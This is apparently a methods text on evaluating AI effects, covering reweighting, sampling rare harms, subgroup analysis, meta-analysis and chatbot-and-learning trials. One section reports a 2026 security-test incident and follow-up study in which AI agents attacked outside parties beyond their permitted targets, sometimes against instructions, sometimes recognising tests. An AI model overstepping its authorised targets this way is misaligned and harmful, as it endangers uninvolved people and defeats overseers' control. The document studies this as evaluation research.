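In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 students use a chatbot for one of three purposes, and each purpose has its own control group. School logs then record a different mix of uses, including one the trial did not cover.

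| Use | Effect on exam score | Share in the trial | Share in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting explanations | +0.15 | 60% | 30% |
| Checking finished work | +0.05 | 30% | 20% |
| Getting complete answers | −0.30 | 10% | 40% |
| Planning revision | Unknown | 0% | 10% |

The average effect in the trial is +0.075 standard deviations. When weighted by their shares in the logs, the three measured uses contribute 0.045 + 0.010 − 0.120 = −0.065, so the chatbot appears to harm learning. The standard error also rises from 0.020 to 0.027, because the 10% of students who got complete answers determine 40% of the weight in the new average.

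Weighting cannot supply the effect of planning revision, the missing use, so it is more honest to give a range. If planning revision changes scores by somewhere between −0.3 and +0.3, the overall effect is between −0.095 and −0.035. Many researchers would instead leave it out and rescale the other shares to 100%, which assumes that its effect equals the average of the rest. The conclusion that the overall effect is negative holds here because planning revision is only 10% of the total. If it were 30%, the range would probably include zero.

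Reweighting can also correct for differences between people, and small differences may matter a lot. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare their chatbots with a campaign advertisement that had moved opinion on the minimum wage by 9.7 points in an earlier experiment. The two groups of participants differed only slightly on ten background measures, yet reweighting the earlier group to resemble the later one reduced the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points.

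The weights must use the same unit as the effect. Logs usually count messages or conversations, so one student who sends 500 messages counts as much as fifty who send ten each. If a trial measures the effect per student, the weights should be shares of students. Reweighting also assumes that each use has the same effect in the trial as elsewhere, which may be wrong when students choose how to use the chatbot. The next section covers the separate problem of estimating which features change an effect.

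### Sampling by frequency or by severity

A random sample of real conversations shows what usually happens, but it will almost certainly miss rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to cause harm, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. If a random sample of n cases contains no examples, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, which here is 3 in 1,000. Rare events can still be numerous. People sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so something that occurs in one message per million would occur 18,000 times a week.

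The alternative is to choose cases by how bad the outcome could be. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities do this when they test models on biology or hacking, which make up a tiny share of use. This finds problems that random sampling misses, but it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. If a model gives dangerous help on 20% of hand-picked requests, evaluators can't work out how often it does so across all conversations without knowing how common such requests are.

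The better sampling method depends on the claim. "Students who use chatbots learn less" is about typical use, so testing it requires sampling uses by frequency. Sampling by severity is better for "This model is safe to release", which is mostly about the worst uses. Researchers need both methods to estimate total harm, because each use contributes its frequency multiplied by its severity.

Evaluators can sample dangerous cases more heavily, then weight the results by each category's share of real use. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of average harm comes from sampling each category in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of harm within it. If dangerous requests are 0.1% of use but the standard deviation of their harm is 1,000 times that of other requests, they should make up about half of the sample. However, evaluators have to guess how much harm varies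 within each category before collecting the data.

Someone also has to find the dangerous cases. In an invented example, a company has logs of a million conversations, and a filter flags 1,000 of them. Staff review 500 flagged conversations and find that 50 are harmful, which suggests about 100 among all those flagged. They also review 500 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, up to 0.6% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, which is about 6,000. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 100 to 6,100, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about what the filter missed. If the company reports only the 100, it leaves out any harmful conversations among the unflagged ones. Even a good estimate of harmful conversations would not show how many people go on to cause harm, which the later section on misuse covers.

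### A security incident and the models behind it

Claims about how models behave depend on samples too, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills, with some safety filters switched off and access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the runs covered seven models. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, although no real-world harm resulted.

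"AI agents misbehaved in 8% of runs" would be accurate but misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten cases came from 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), which leaves one case in the other models' 79 runs combined (about 1%). If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall figure would have been higher without any model behaving differently.

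In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into the incident, partly because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replaced the single challenge with 100 simulated ones and tested eight models. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model then tried to attack an outside party.

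| Model | Company | Runs that reached the final stage of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The average is 13.5%, but it doesn't describe any of the eight models well. The standard deviation between them is about 22 points, so if we treat them as a random sample of recent models, the average has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Knowing which company made a model does little to predict its result, since each company has models near the top and the bottom. Even models with similar names can have very different results, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of 200.

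The rates also depended on the scenario. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues let models resume a simulated copy of the original incident, starting just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Six of the seven models tested this way often carried out the attack, including Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which almost never attacked in the 100 new scenarios. A researcher who had used only the copy of the incident would have judged those two models much more dangerous than one who had used only the new scenarios.

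Some results hardly varied. All eight models frequently investigated outside targets, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes went on to develop and test an attack. In the copy of the incident, the six models that attacked often did so in situations where, if asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. Adding evidence that the maintainer was real changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack made a large difference, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These patterns support a broader claim than any of the percentages do, which is that for several recent models from two companies, asking a model whether an action is harmful is not a reliable test of whether it will take that action.

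Two models with the same rate may also have reached it for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate might rise in scenarios where an attack is easier. As Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, such reasoning may not reveal the cause of a model's behaviour, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the two scores as equivalent.

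A model may also recognize the sample as a test, a problem psychologists don't have with nouns and verbs. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have improved or are better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% might not apply to real systems.

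All 100 scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to other work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier evaluation, tested four models in different scenarios and found no confirmed sabotage. Anthropic reported similar incidents in its own tests but considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. This claim is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in its being true, and results from 100 hacking challenges can neither confirm nor refute it. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use would require a sample of the long tasks that people give these models.

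## Measuring how far effects differ

A study with a varied sample can report more than one average. It can also estimate how much the effect differs between kinds of student, task or chatbot, although this takes far more data than most studies collect.

### Effects that depend on the person

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, write the conditional average treatment effect, the average effect among people who share certain features, as:

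effect for people with features z = E[Y(1) | z] − E[Y(0) | z]

Here z might be "novice", and the vertical bar means "among people with". In a randomized trial, researchers estimate this effect by comparing the average scores of novices in the two groups.

To compare novices with experienced students, researchers usually fit one equation to everybody:

score = a + (b × T) + (c × G) + (d × T × G) + error

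T is 1 for students with the chatbot and 0 for the rest, while G is 1 for experienced students and 0 for novices. The chatbot's effect is b for novices and b + d for experienced students. The difference between these effects is d, which statisticians call the interaction. If b is −3 and d is 5, novices lose 3 points and experienced students gain 2.

People often misread b, the effect for the group coded 0, as the average effect. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a hospital study with this error. Its authors concluded that leadership helps staff learn from safety incidents, and helps more in small hospitals. But in their equation, the effect was about 1 in small hospitals and about zero in large ones.

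Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Suppose a chatbot raises scores by 0.25 standard deviations among novices and 0.15 among experienced students, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

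Even a well-estimated interaction doesn't show why the effects differ. Researchers can randomize who gets the chatbot but not who is experienced, and experienced students may also be older or more motivated. To find out whether training novices would improve the chatbot's effect on them, researchers would have to randomize the training too.

### How many people it takes

Gelman explains the cost of estimating an interaction with two formulas. In a trial of N people, with half in each condition and two equally large kinds of people, the standard errors are:

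standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The interaction has twice the standard error because it compares four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, instead of two averages from half of them. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times the sample.

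The next table applies the formulas to a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each quantity at the usual 5% significance level. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction | People needed to detect the average | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 780 | 12,500 |
| +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 780 | 3,100 |
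| +0.40 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.40 | 780 | 780 |
| +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 12,500 | 500 |

The first row is the case Gelman considers a reasonable default, in which everyone benefits and some people benefit a little more. In the last row, the effects have opposite signs, and the interaction is much easier to detect than the average effect. So the differences that most weaken a general claim are also the easiest to detect, provided that researchers measure the right feature.

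These numbers may be too low for two reasons. If one group makes up only 10% of the sample, the numbers in the last column nearly triple. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would raise every sample size by about 70%. Even at the 5% level, Paskov and colleagues' median uplift study, with 110 participants, would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is larger than almost any effect in education.

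A small study can also exaggerate the interactions it does detect. Gelman considers a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and an interaction half the size of that effect. The trial has about a 10% chance of finding the interaction significant, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value. For such trials, Gelman advises reporting the interaction with its uncertainty and ignoring significance.

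### Subgroup fishing

If researchers test enough subgroups, some will appear to differ by chance. The ISIS-2 trial of aspirin enrolled more than 17,000 people who had just had a heart attack. Within a month, 9.4% of those given aspirin had died, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. The analysts then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be. According to *Current misconception 3*, 150 patients born under Libra or Gemini died with aspirin and 147 with the placebo, so aspirin seemed useless for people with those signs. Among Capricorns, it seemed to halve the death rate.

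Nobody would believe a trial result showing that aspirin works differently by star sign, but if the same numbers had come from "anxious" and "confident" chatbot users, somebody would probably have published an explanation. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even when no real differences exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues found subgroup results in 40% of 189 trials published in top economics journals since 2006.

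The simplest remedy is to name a few moderators before seeing the data, predict the direction in which each will change the effect, and correct the significance tests for the number of moderators tested. This is standard in medicine, but it can miss real differences that nobody expected. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, give this as a reason to develop methods that search the data more safely.

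Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups. In its simplest form:

pooled estimate = (w × the group's own estimate) + ((1 − w) × the overall average)

w = variance of true effects between groups ÷ (that variance + the squared standard error of the group's estimate)

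Suppose a tutor's average effect across twelve schools is 0.10, and true effects differ between schools by a standard deviation of 0.10. One school's own estimate is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.20. The weight on that estimate, w, is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate for the school is 0.18. Most of its apparent success was probably luck. Partial pooling would also pull the estimates for Librans and Capricorns toward the average. Its weakness is that it does the same to small groups whose effects really are unusual. If the tutor harms dyslexic students, for example, their estimate will stay close to everybody else's until there are enough data.

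Machine learning can search through many features at once. Wager and Athey's causal forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Each tree splits people by features such as age and earlier grades until the groups are small, then estimates the effect in each group as the average outcome with the treatment minus the average without it. Wager and Athey also require the trees to be "honest", for example by using some people to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. Otherwise the same chance result could both create a group and inflate its estimated effect.

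Chernozhukov and colleagues aim for less than an effect for each person, and their method works with any machine-learning algorithm:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a model that predicts each person's effect from their features.
3. Sort the second half into groups by predicted effect, from lowest to highest.
4. Within each group, compare people who received the treatment with people who didn't.
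5. Repeat with many different random splits and report the median results.

If the predictions don't predict real differences, the effects will be similar across the groups in the fourth step. Repeating the split stops researchers from choosing, perhaps unconsciously, a split that supports what they already believed. Researchers can also compare the characteristics of the people who gained most and least.

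Checking on held-out data matters because an impressive prediction may be mostly noise. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tried 17 methods, including causal forests, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke. Each trial had about 20,000 patients, and few AI trials have a tenth as many participants. In the training data, patients who were predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse with it. The pattern disappeared in the held-out patients, and none of the methods passed the checks reliably. Perhaps aspirin's effect hardly varies, or it varies with something the trials didn't measure. Either way, a researcher without held-out data would have reported large differences between patients.

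### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether a factor chosen in advance changed the effect of generative AI on real businesses. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The businesses included farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had run the business for about a year.

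The researchers randomly gave half of the owners a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4. They used the system prompt to instruct it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got business guides from the International Labour Organization, which almost nobody seems to have used. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business. The study therefore came close to comparing the assistant with no help, except that both groups knew they had received something.

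Three surveys before the experiment and four after it asked about profits and revenue, which the researchers combined into one index. They had announced in advance that they would compare owners above and below the median on that index before the experiment. The 2024 draft reported these effects, in standard deviations:

| Group | Effect of the assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
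| Weaker performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the difference between the two groups at over 0.20. In money terms, the assistant made weaker performers do nearly 10% worse, while stronger performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The "may" is appropriate because the interval for stronger performers includes zero. The harm to weaker performers and the difference between the groups are better established. "AI advice has no effect on small businesses" would therefore be a bad summary of this trial, even though the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

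Otis and colleagues avoided the worst forms of subgroup fishing by planning three comparisons and correcting for the three tests. They report no clear difference by gender or by earlier use of ChatGPT. The p-value for the difference by business performance rose from 0.01 to 0.03 after this correction. In the 2024 draft, they also applied Chernozhukov and colleagues' method. The half of owners with lower predicted effects lost 0.27 standard deviations on average, and the other half gained 0.35. Stronger performers were much more common in the half with higher predicted effects.

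The proposed reason for the split is that weaker performers chose worse advice from similar lists. Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar answers, and a model trained on the messages could not predict which group an owner belonged to. Among weaker performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Such changes can cut revenue or add costs without bringing in more customers. Stronger performers more often described specific ideas they had worked out with the assistant, such as another source of power during blackouts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access."

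This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the effects, because the researchers looked for it after seeing the results and nobody randomized which suggestions the owners followed. In another 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead suggested that the split arose because weaker performers asked for help with harder tasks. A trial could test the newer explanation by giving some owners a human coach to help them choose among the suggestions.

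The result also needs replication because it is a subgroup difference in a trial with no detectable average effect. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* raises concerns about building new trials on such findings. It treats subgroup findings as more reliable when researchers defined the subgroups in advance and pooled data from several trials, but even those can disappoint. One such analysis suggested that the drug alteplase works between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a later trial confirmed it. The next trial of a drug called GTN, however, did not confirm a pooled finding that it helps when given within six hours.

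### The spread across studies

When several studies have measured similar effects, a meta-analysis can estimate how much the true effects differ between them. The usual model is:

result of a study = μ + (how far this study's true effect is from μ) + (chance error in this study)

μ is the average true effect. The variance of the middle term is the between-study variance, τ², and its square root, τ, is the typical distance of a study's true effect from the average. Statisticians estimate τ by checking how much more the results vary than chance error alone would explain.

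A confidence interval around μ describes only the uncertainty about the average. Somebody about to use a chatbot in a new school needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably fall. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, calculate it as:

prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies.

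Suppose 20 studies of AI tutors have an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.08 and a τ of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or 0.14 to 0.46, so tutors almost certainly help on average. With 20 studies, t is 2.09 and the prediction interval is 0.30 ± 2.09 × √(0.35² + 0.08²), or about −0.45 to 1.05, so the next school could see serious harm or a large benefit.

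With 200 studies of the same kind, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.25 to 0.35, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.4 to 1.0. To narrow the prediction interval much, researchers would have to learn which features distinguish the good settings from the bad ones.

Siemens and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of settings in which the effect would be large enough to matter. If a school cares only about effects larger than 0.1 in either direction, the tutors in the example would help in about 71% of settings, harm in 14% and make little difference in 15%. In a real meta-analysis of 22 studies, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved quality of life by about 7 points on average. Siemens and colleagues expect a worthwhile benefit in 65% of comparable studies and harm in about 3%.

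Many meta-analyses report a different number, I², which is the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. It doesn't measure how large those differences are. In the tutor example, I² is about 96% because the studies are precise. If every study had far fewer students, I² could be 50% with the same spread of true effects.

Prediction intervals usually assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and they depend on τ, which is hard to estimate from a handful of studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of between 3 and 100 studies. When studies were few, even methods that covered 95% of true effects on average produced many intervals that covered nearly all of them and others that covered far too few. A reader can't tell which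 kind a published interval is.

### LLMs against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared LLMs with human persuaders. A search through May 2025 produced 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. On average, LLMs were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The people in the comparison were also trying to persuade, so this result does not mean that LLMs can't persuade.

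I² was 76%, so about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences. That figure and the sample sizes imply a τ of roughly 0.10 and a prediction interval of about −0.21 to 0.25, so in a new comparison of the same kind, the LLM could be noticeably less or more persuasive than people. "LLMs are as persuasive as humans" is therefore a fair description of the average, but it doesn't predict the result of any one campaign well.

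Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the subject and the format (one message or a conversation) explained why effects differed. None made a significant difference when tested separately, but together they explained 82% of the variance between studies. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, since the equation estimated six numbers from 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

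The studies could not have separated these moderators well in any case. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 experiments used single messages, and all the Claude experiments used conversations. GPT-4 was used in both formats, but for conversations about politics and single messages about health. A difference between models could therefore come from the format, and a difference between formats could come from the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem in their persuasion experiments by randomly varying the model and instructions within one design.

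### Carrying a result to a new model or population

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl have worked out when researchers can calculate an effect in one population from an experiment in another, a property they call transportability. In *Causal Inference and the Data-Fusion Problem* (2016), they start from a diagram of what causes what. They then mark every variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. If some measured features z account for all the marked differences that affect the outcome, the result carries over with this formula:

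P\*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk means "in the new population". This is the same calculation we used earlier to reweight a trial to match school logs, but with kinds of people instead of kinds of use.

The diagram also shows when reweighting is a mistake. Suppose students at two schools know the same amount of algebra, but teachers at one school give twice as many A's because they mark differently. If a tutor's effect depends on students' knowledge, the average effect will be the same in both schools, and reweighting the trial by grades would produce a false difference.

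A new model is harder to handle than a new population because the treatment itself changes. The old trial can still help if the treatment works through steps that researchers can measure separately. Suppose a trial randomized whether a tutor gave full solutions, and found an effect on learning of +0.15 without them and −0.25 with them. The old model gave full solutions to half of its users, for an average effect of −0.05, while tests show that its successor would give them to only 20%. The predicted effect of the successor is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = +0.07. This prediction assumes that the two models don't differ in any other way that affects learning, such as the quality of their hints.

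*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the problem into four dimensions, and a difference along any of them could undermine a generalization from the Kenyan trial.

| Dimension | What could change |
|---|---|
| Population | Older owners, or owners who don't use Facebook |
| Treatment | A newer model, or an assistant that gives one suggestion instead of five |
| Outcome | Whether the business survives for three years |
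| Context | A country with cheaper credit or fewer blackouts |

Context is often the hardest dimension to assess, because most trials take place in only one context. Researchers can't tell from such a trial which features of the context matter, so they have to assume that the features they measured capture the relevant differences.

Egami and Hartman also distinguish predicting the size of an effect elsewhere from predicting only its sign. Predicting the sign requires weaker assumptions. Researchers can deliberately include varied people, treatments, outcomes and contexts in a study, then check how many of them show an effect with the same sign. The Kenyan result probably fails this easier test within the study's own sample.

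Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies social media, argues in *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023) that time causes a deeper problem, because people always apply research to a future that researchers can't sample. This hardly matters for stable subjects, but social media platforms and their users may change before a study appears, so knowledge about them decays. Reweighting can't fix this, because nobody has data on next year's users.

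Munger's argument applies at least as strongly to AI. METR's estimate for experienced developers went from a 19% slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year. The Kenyan trial tested a 2023 model, and a current model might give weaker performers fewer generic suggestions. Ordinary prediction intervals don't account for this kind of change, because they describe settings similar to those already studied. If the effects in the example of 20 tutor studies also drifted unpredictably by about 0.2 standard deviations a year, the interval for a school two years later would widen to about −0.66 to 1.26.

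Findings go out of date at different speeds, and those about how people behave may last longer than those about what one model can do. Researchers can measure how quickly a finding goes out of date by repeating the same trial each year with whatever model people are then using. If the effect is changing quickly, they would learn more from these repeated trials than from a single trial with five times as many participants.

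### Two plans for better studies

In *Behavioural Science Is Unlikely to Change the World without a Heterogeneity Revolution*, Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that researchers too often test a treatment on whoever is available, then treat the average effect as a property of the treatment. When a later study finds a smaller effect, people suspect that the first was wrong, although the two samples may have differed. Bryan and colleagues want researchers to treat differences between effects as a main result rather than a nuisance. They propose recruiting samples that represent the target population, measuring likely moderators of people and places, and sharing the cost of the infrastructure this requires.

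They hold up the National Study of Learning Mindsets, which Yeager led, as a model. It used a random sample of US public high schools to test a short online lesson teaching that people can develop their intellectual abilities. The lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. It worked better in schools where other students approved of taking on hard work, a difference that a trial in one willing school could not have shown.

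In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose a more radical change. They think most experiments on a topic differ in so many ways that nobody can combine their results properly. The persuasion meta-analysis had the same problem. In an integrative experiment, researchers first list all the dimensions on which studies of a question could differ. They run many small experiments at different points in that space, fit a model that predicts the effect at untested points, and choose the next experiments where they would learn most. A theory gains support by predicting results across the space, including at untested points.

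For chatbots and learning, the space could be the 243 combinations of system, users, task, comparison and outcome counted earlier. Testing 100 people on each of 60 combinations would take 6,000 participants. The estimated effect for each combination would have a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations, too large for the estimate to be very informative by itself. The model would also have to use data from neighbouring combinations, as partial pooling does.

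With a representative sample of schools, a ministry can estimate the average effect for the country and accurately measure a few reasons why schools differ, but usually for only one treatment. An integrative experiment is better for finding where an effect reverses than for estimating a national average, because it varies the treatment and the task much more widely and often uses online volunteers.

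Cost is a serious objection to both, but more so for some outcomes than others. Nine-minute conversations about politics are cheap enough to repeat under hundreds of conditions, and software can vary a chatbot's instructions at almost no expense. Studying a term of algebra or weeks of laboratory work costs far more per participant, so researchers can rarely afford to test more than two or three planned moderators and would do better to pool their trials under a common protocol.

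The other objection is that both plans need more theory than the field has. Researchers have to choose which moderators to measure or which dimensions to include, and they can't learn from the data that a feature matters if nobody recorded it. Almaatouq and colleagues can reply that an explicit list at least lets critics see what is missing and add it. A theory can also be useful even if it is wrong. Otis and colleagues compared stronger and weaker businesses because earlier experiments had suggested that AI helps weaker performers most, and their results suggested the opposite.

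## Working through the evidence that chatbots harm learning

Some careful trials have found that chatbots harm learning, others that they improve it, and still others that they make no detectable difference. These results conflict much less once we look at which chatbot students had, what they did with it, and how researchers tested them afterwards.

### One trial with two chatbots

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial there with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems on it and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

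Only the practice period differed between the three groups. The control group had the textbook and their notes. A second group also had a laptop with GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface to GPT-4, which was prompted to help the student solve the current problem. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same interface and model. Its prompt also included the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

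| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | −5.4 points (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | −0.4 points (−2.9 to +2.1) |

Relative to the control group, students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were very effective.

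The same trial therefore supports both "a GPT-4 chatbot harmed learning" and "a GPT-4 chatbot did little harm", because it tested two versions of the chatbot. If the researchers had pooled the two, with equal numbers of students using each, they would have reported a loss of 2.9 points, which is not the effect of either version. The paper's title became more precise. The working paper was called *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the title included "Without Guardrails" by the time the journal PNAS published it in 2025.

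The gap between the two chatbots' exam results is 5.0 points. Because both estimates use the same control group, the gap's standard error is at most about 2.6 points, so the gap is probably real.

GPT Base could have harmed learning because students copied its answers without thinking or because its mistakes misled them. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it was often wrong, students' practice scores fell sharply, but their scores on the matching exam problems fell much less. The researchers conclude that copying was the main cause of the harm.

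The trial's estimates imply that a GPT Base that never made mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, roughly two-thirds of the full loss, but the standard error is 2.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. This uncertainty matters because current models rarely get school algebra wrong. The trial is good evidence about the chatbot it tested, which was wrong half the time, but much weaker evidence about an accurate one.

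GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the trial also can't show which feature protected students. Separating their effects would have required a third chatbot that had the solutions and could reveal them.

Asking the students would not have revealed the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Press coverage could overstate the harm. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students who used GPT Base as a crutch were "entirely unprepared" to solve similar problems alone. On average, they scored 27%, compared with 32% for the control group.

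### Gains from ordinary ChatGPT

A trial of ordinary ChatGPT found the opposite effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students either to a group with a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o or to a group that could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and about a week later took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

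| Outcome without AI | Effect of allowing AI (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test at once | +0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | +0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later | +0.24 | 0.083 |

The first result may be somewhat too high, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the later effects are less certain, and neither reaches the usual 5% significance level.

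These are the effects of allowing students to use AI, and about a third of those who could use the ChatGPT account did not. For students who used AI because they were allowed to, the estimated gain on the first test was 0.41 standard deviations.

Both groups studied for about the same time, on average nearly 33 minutes. At home, a student might use ChatGPT to finish an assignment in ten minutes and then do something else. We can split the effect on learning into two parts:

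amount learned = hours of study × amount learned per hour

If a chatbot raises the amount learned per hour by 20% but students study for 30% fewer hours, they learn 16% less overall (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Contractor and Reyes designed their trial to measure only the amount learned per hour. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same as them. So "ChatGPT helps students learn more from an hour of study" and "students with ChatGPT learn less" could both be true.

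### Asking for explanations or handing over the essay

The Middlebury students also used ChatGPT in different ways. A research assistant read their conversations and sorted the users into those who worked with the AI (for instance, by asking for explanations), those who had it do the work for them, and those who did both. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group compared with the students who were not allowed to use AI.

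| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
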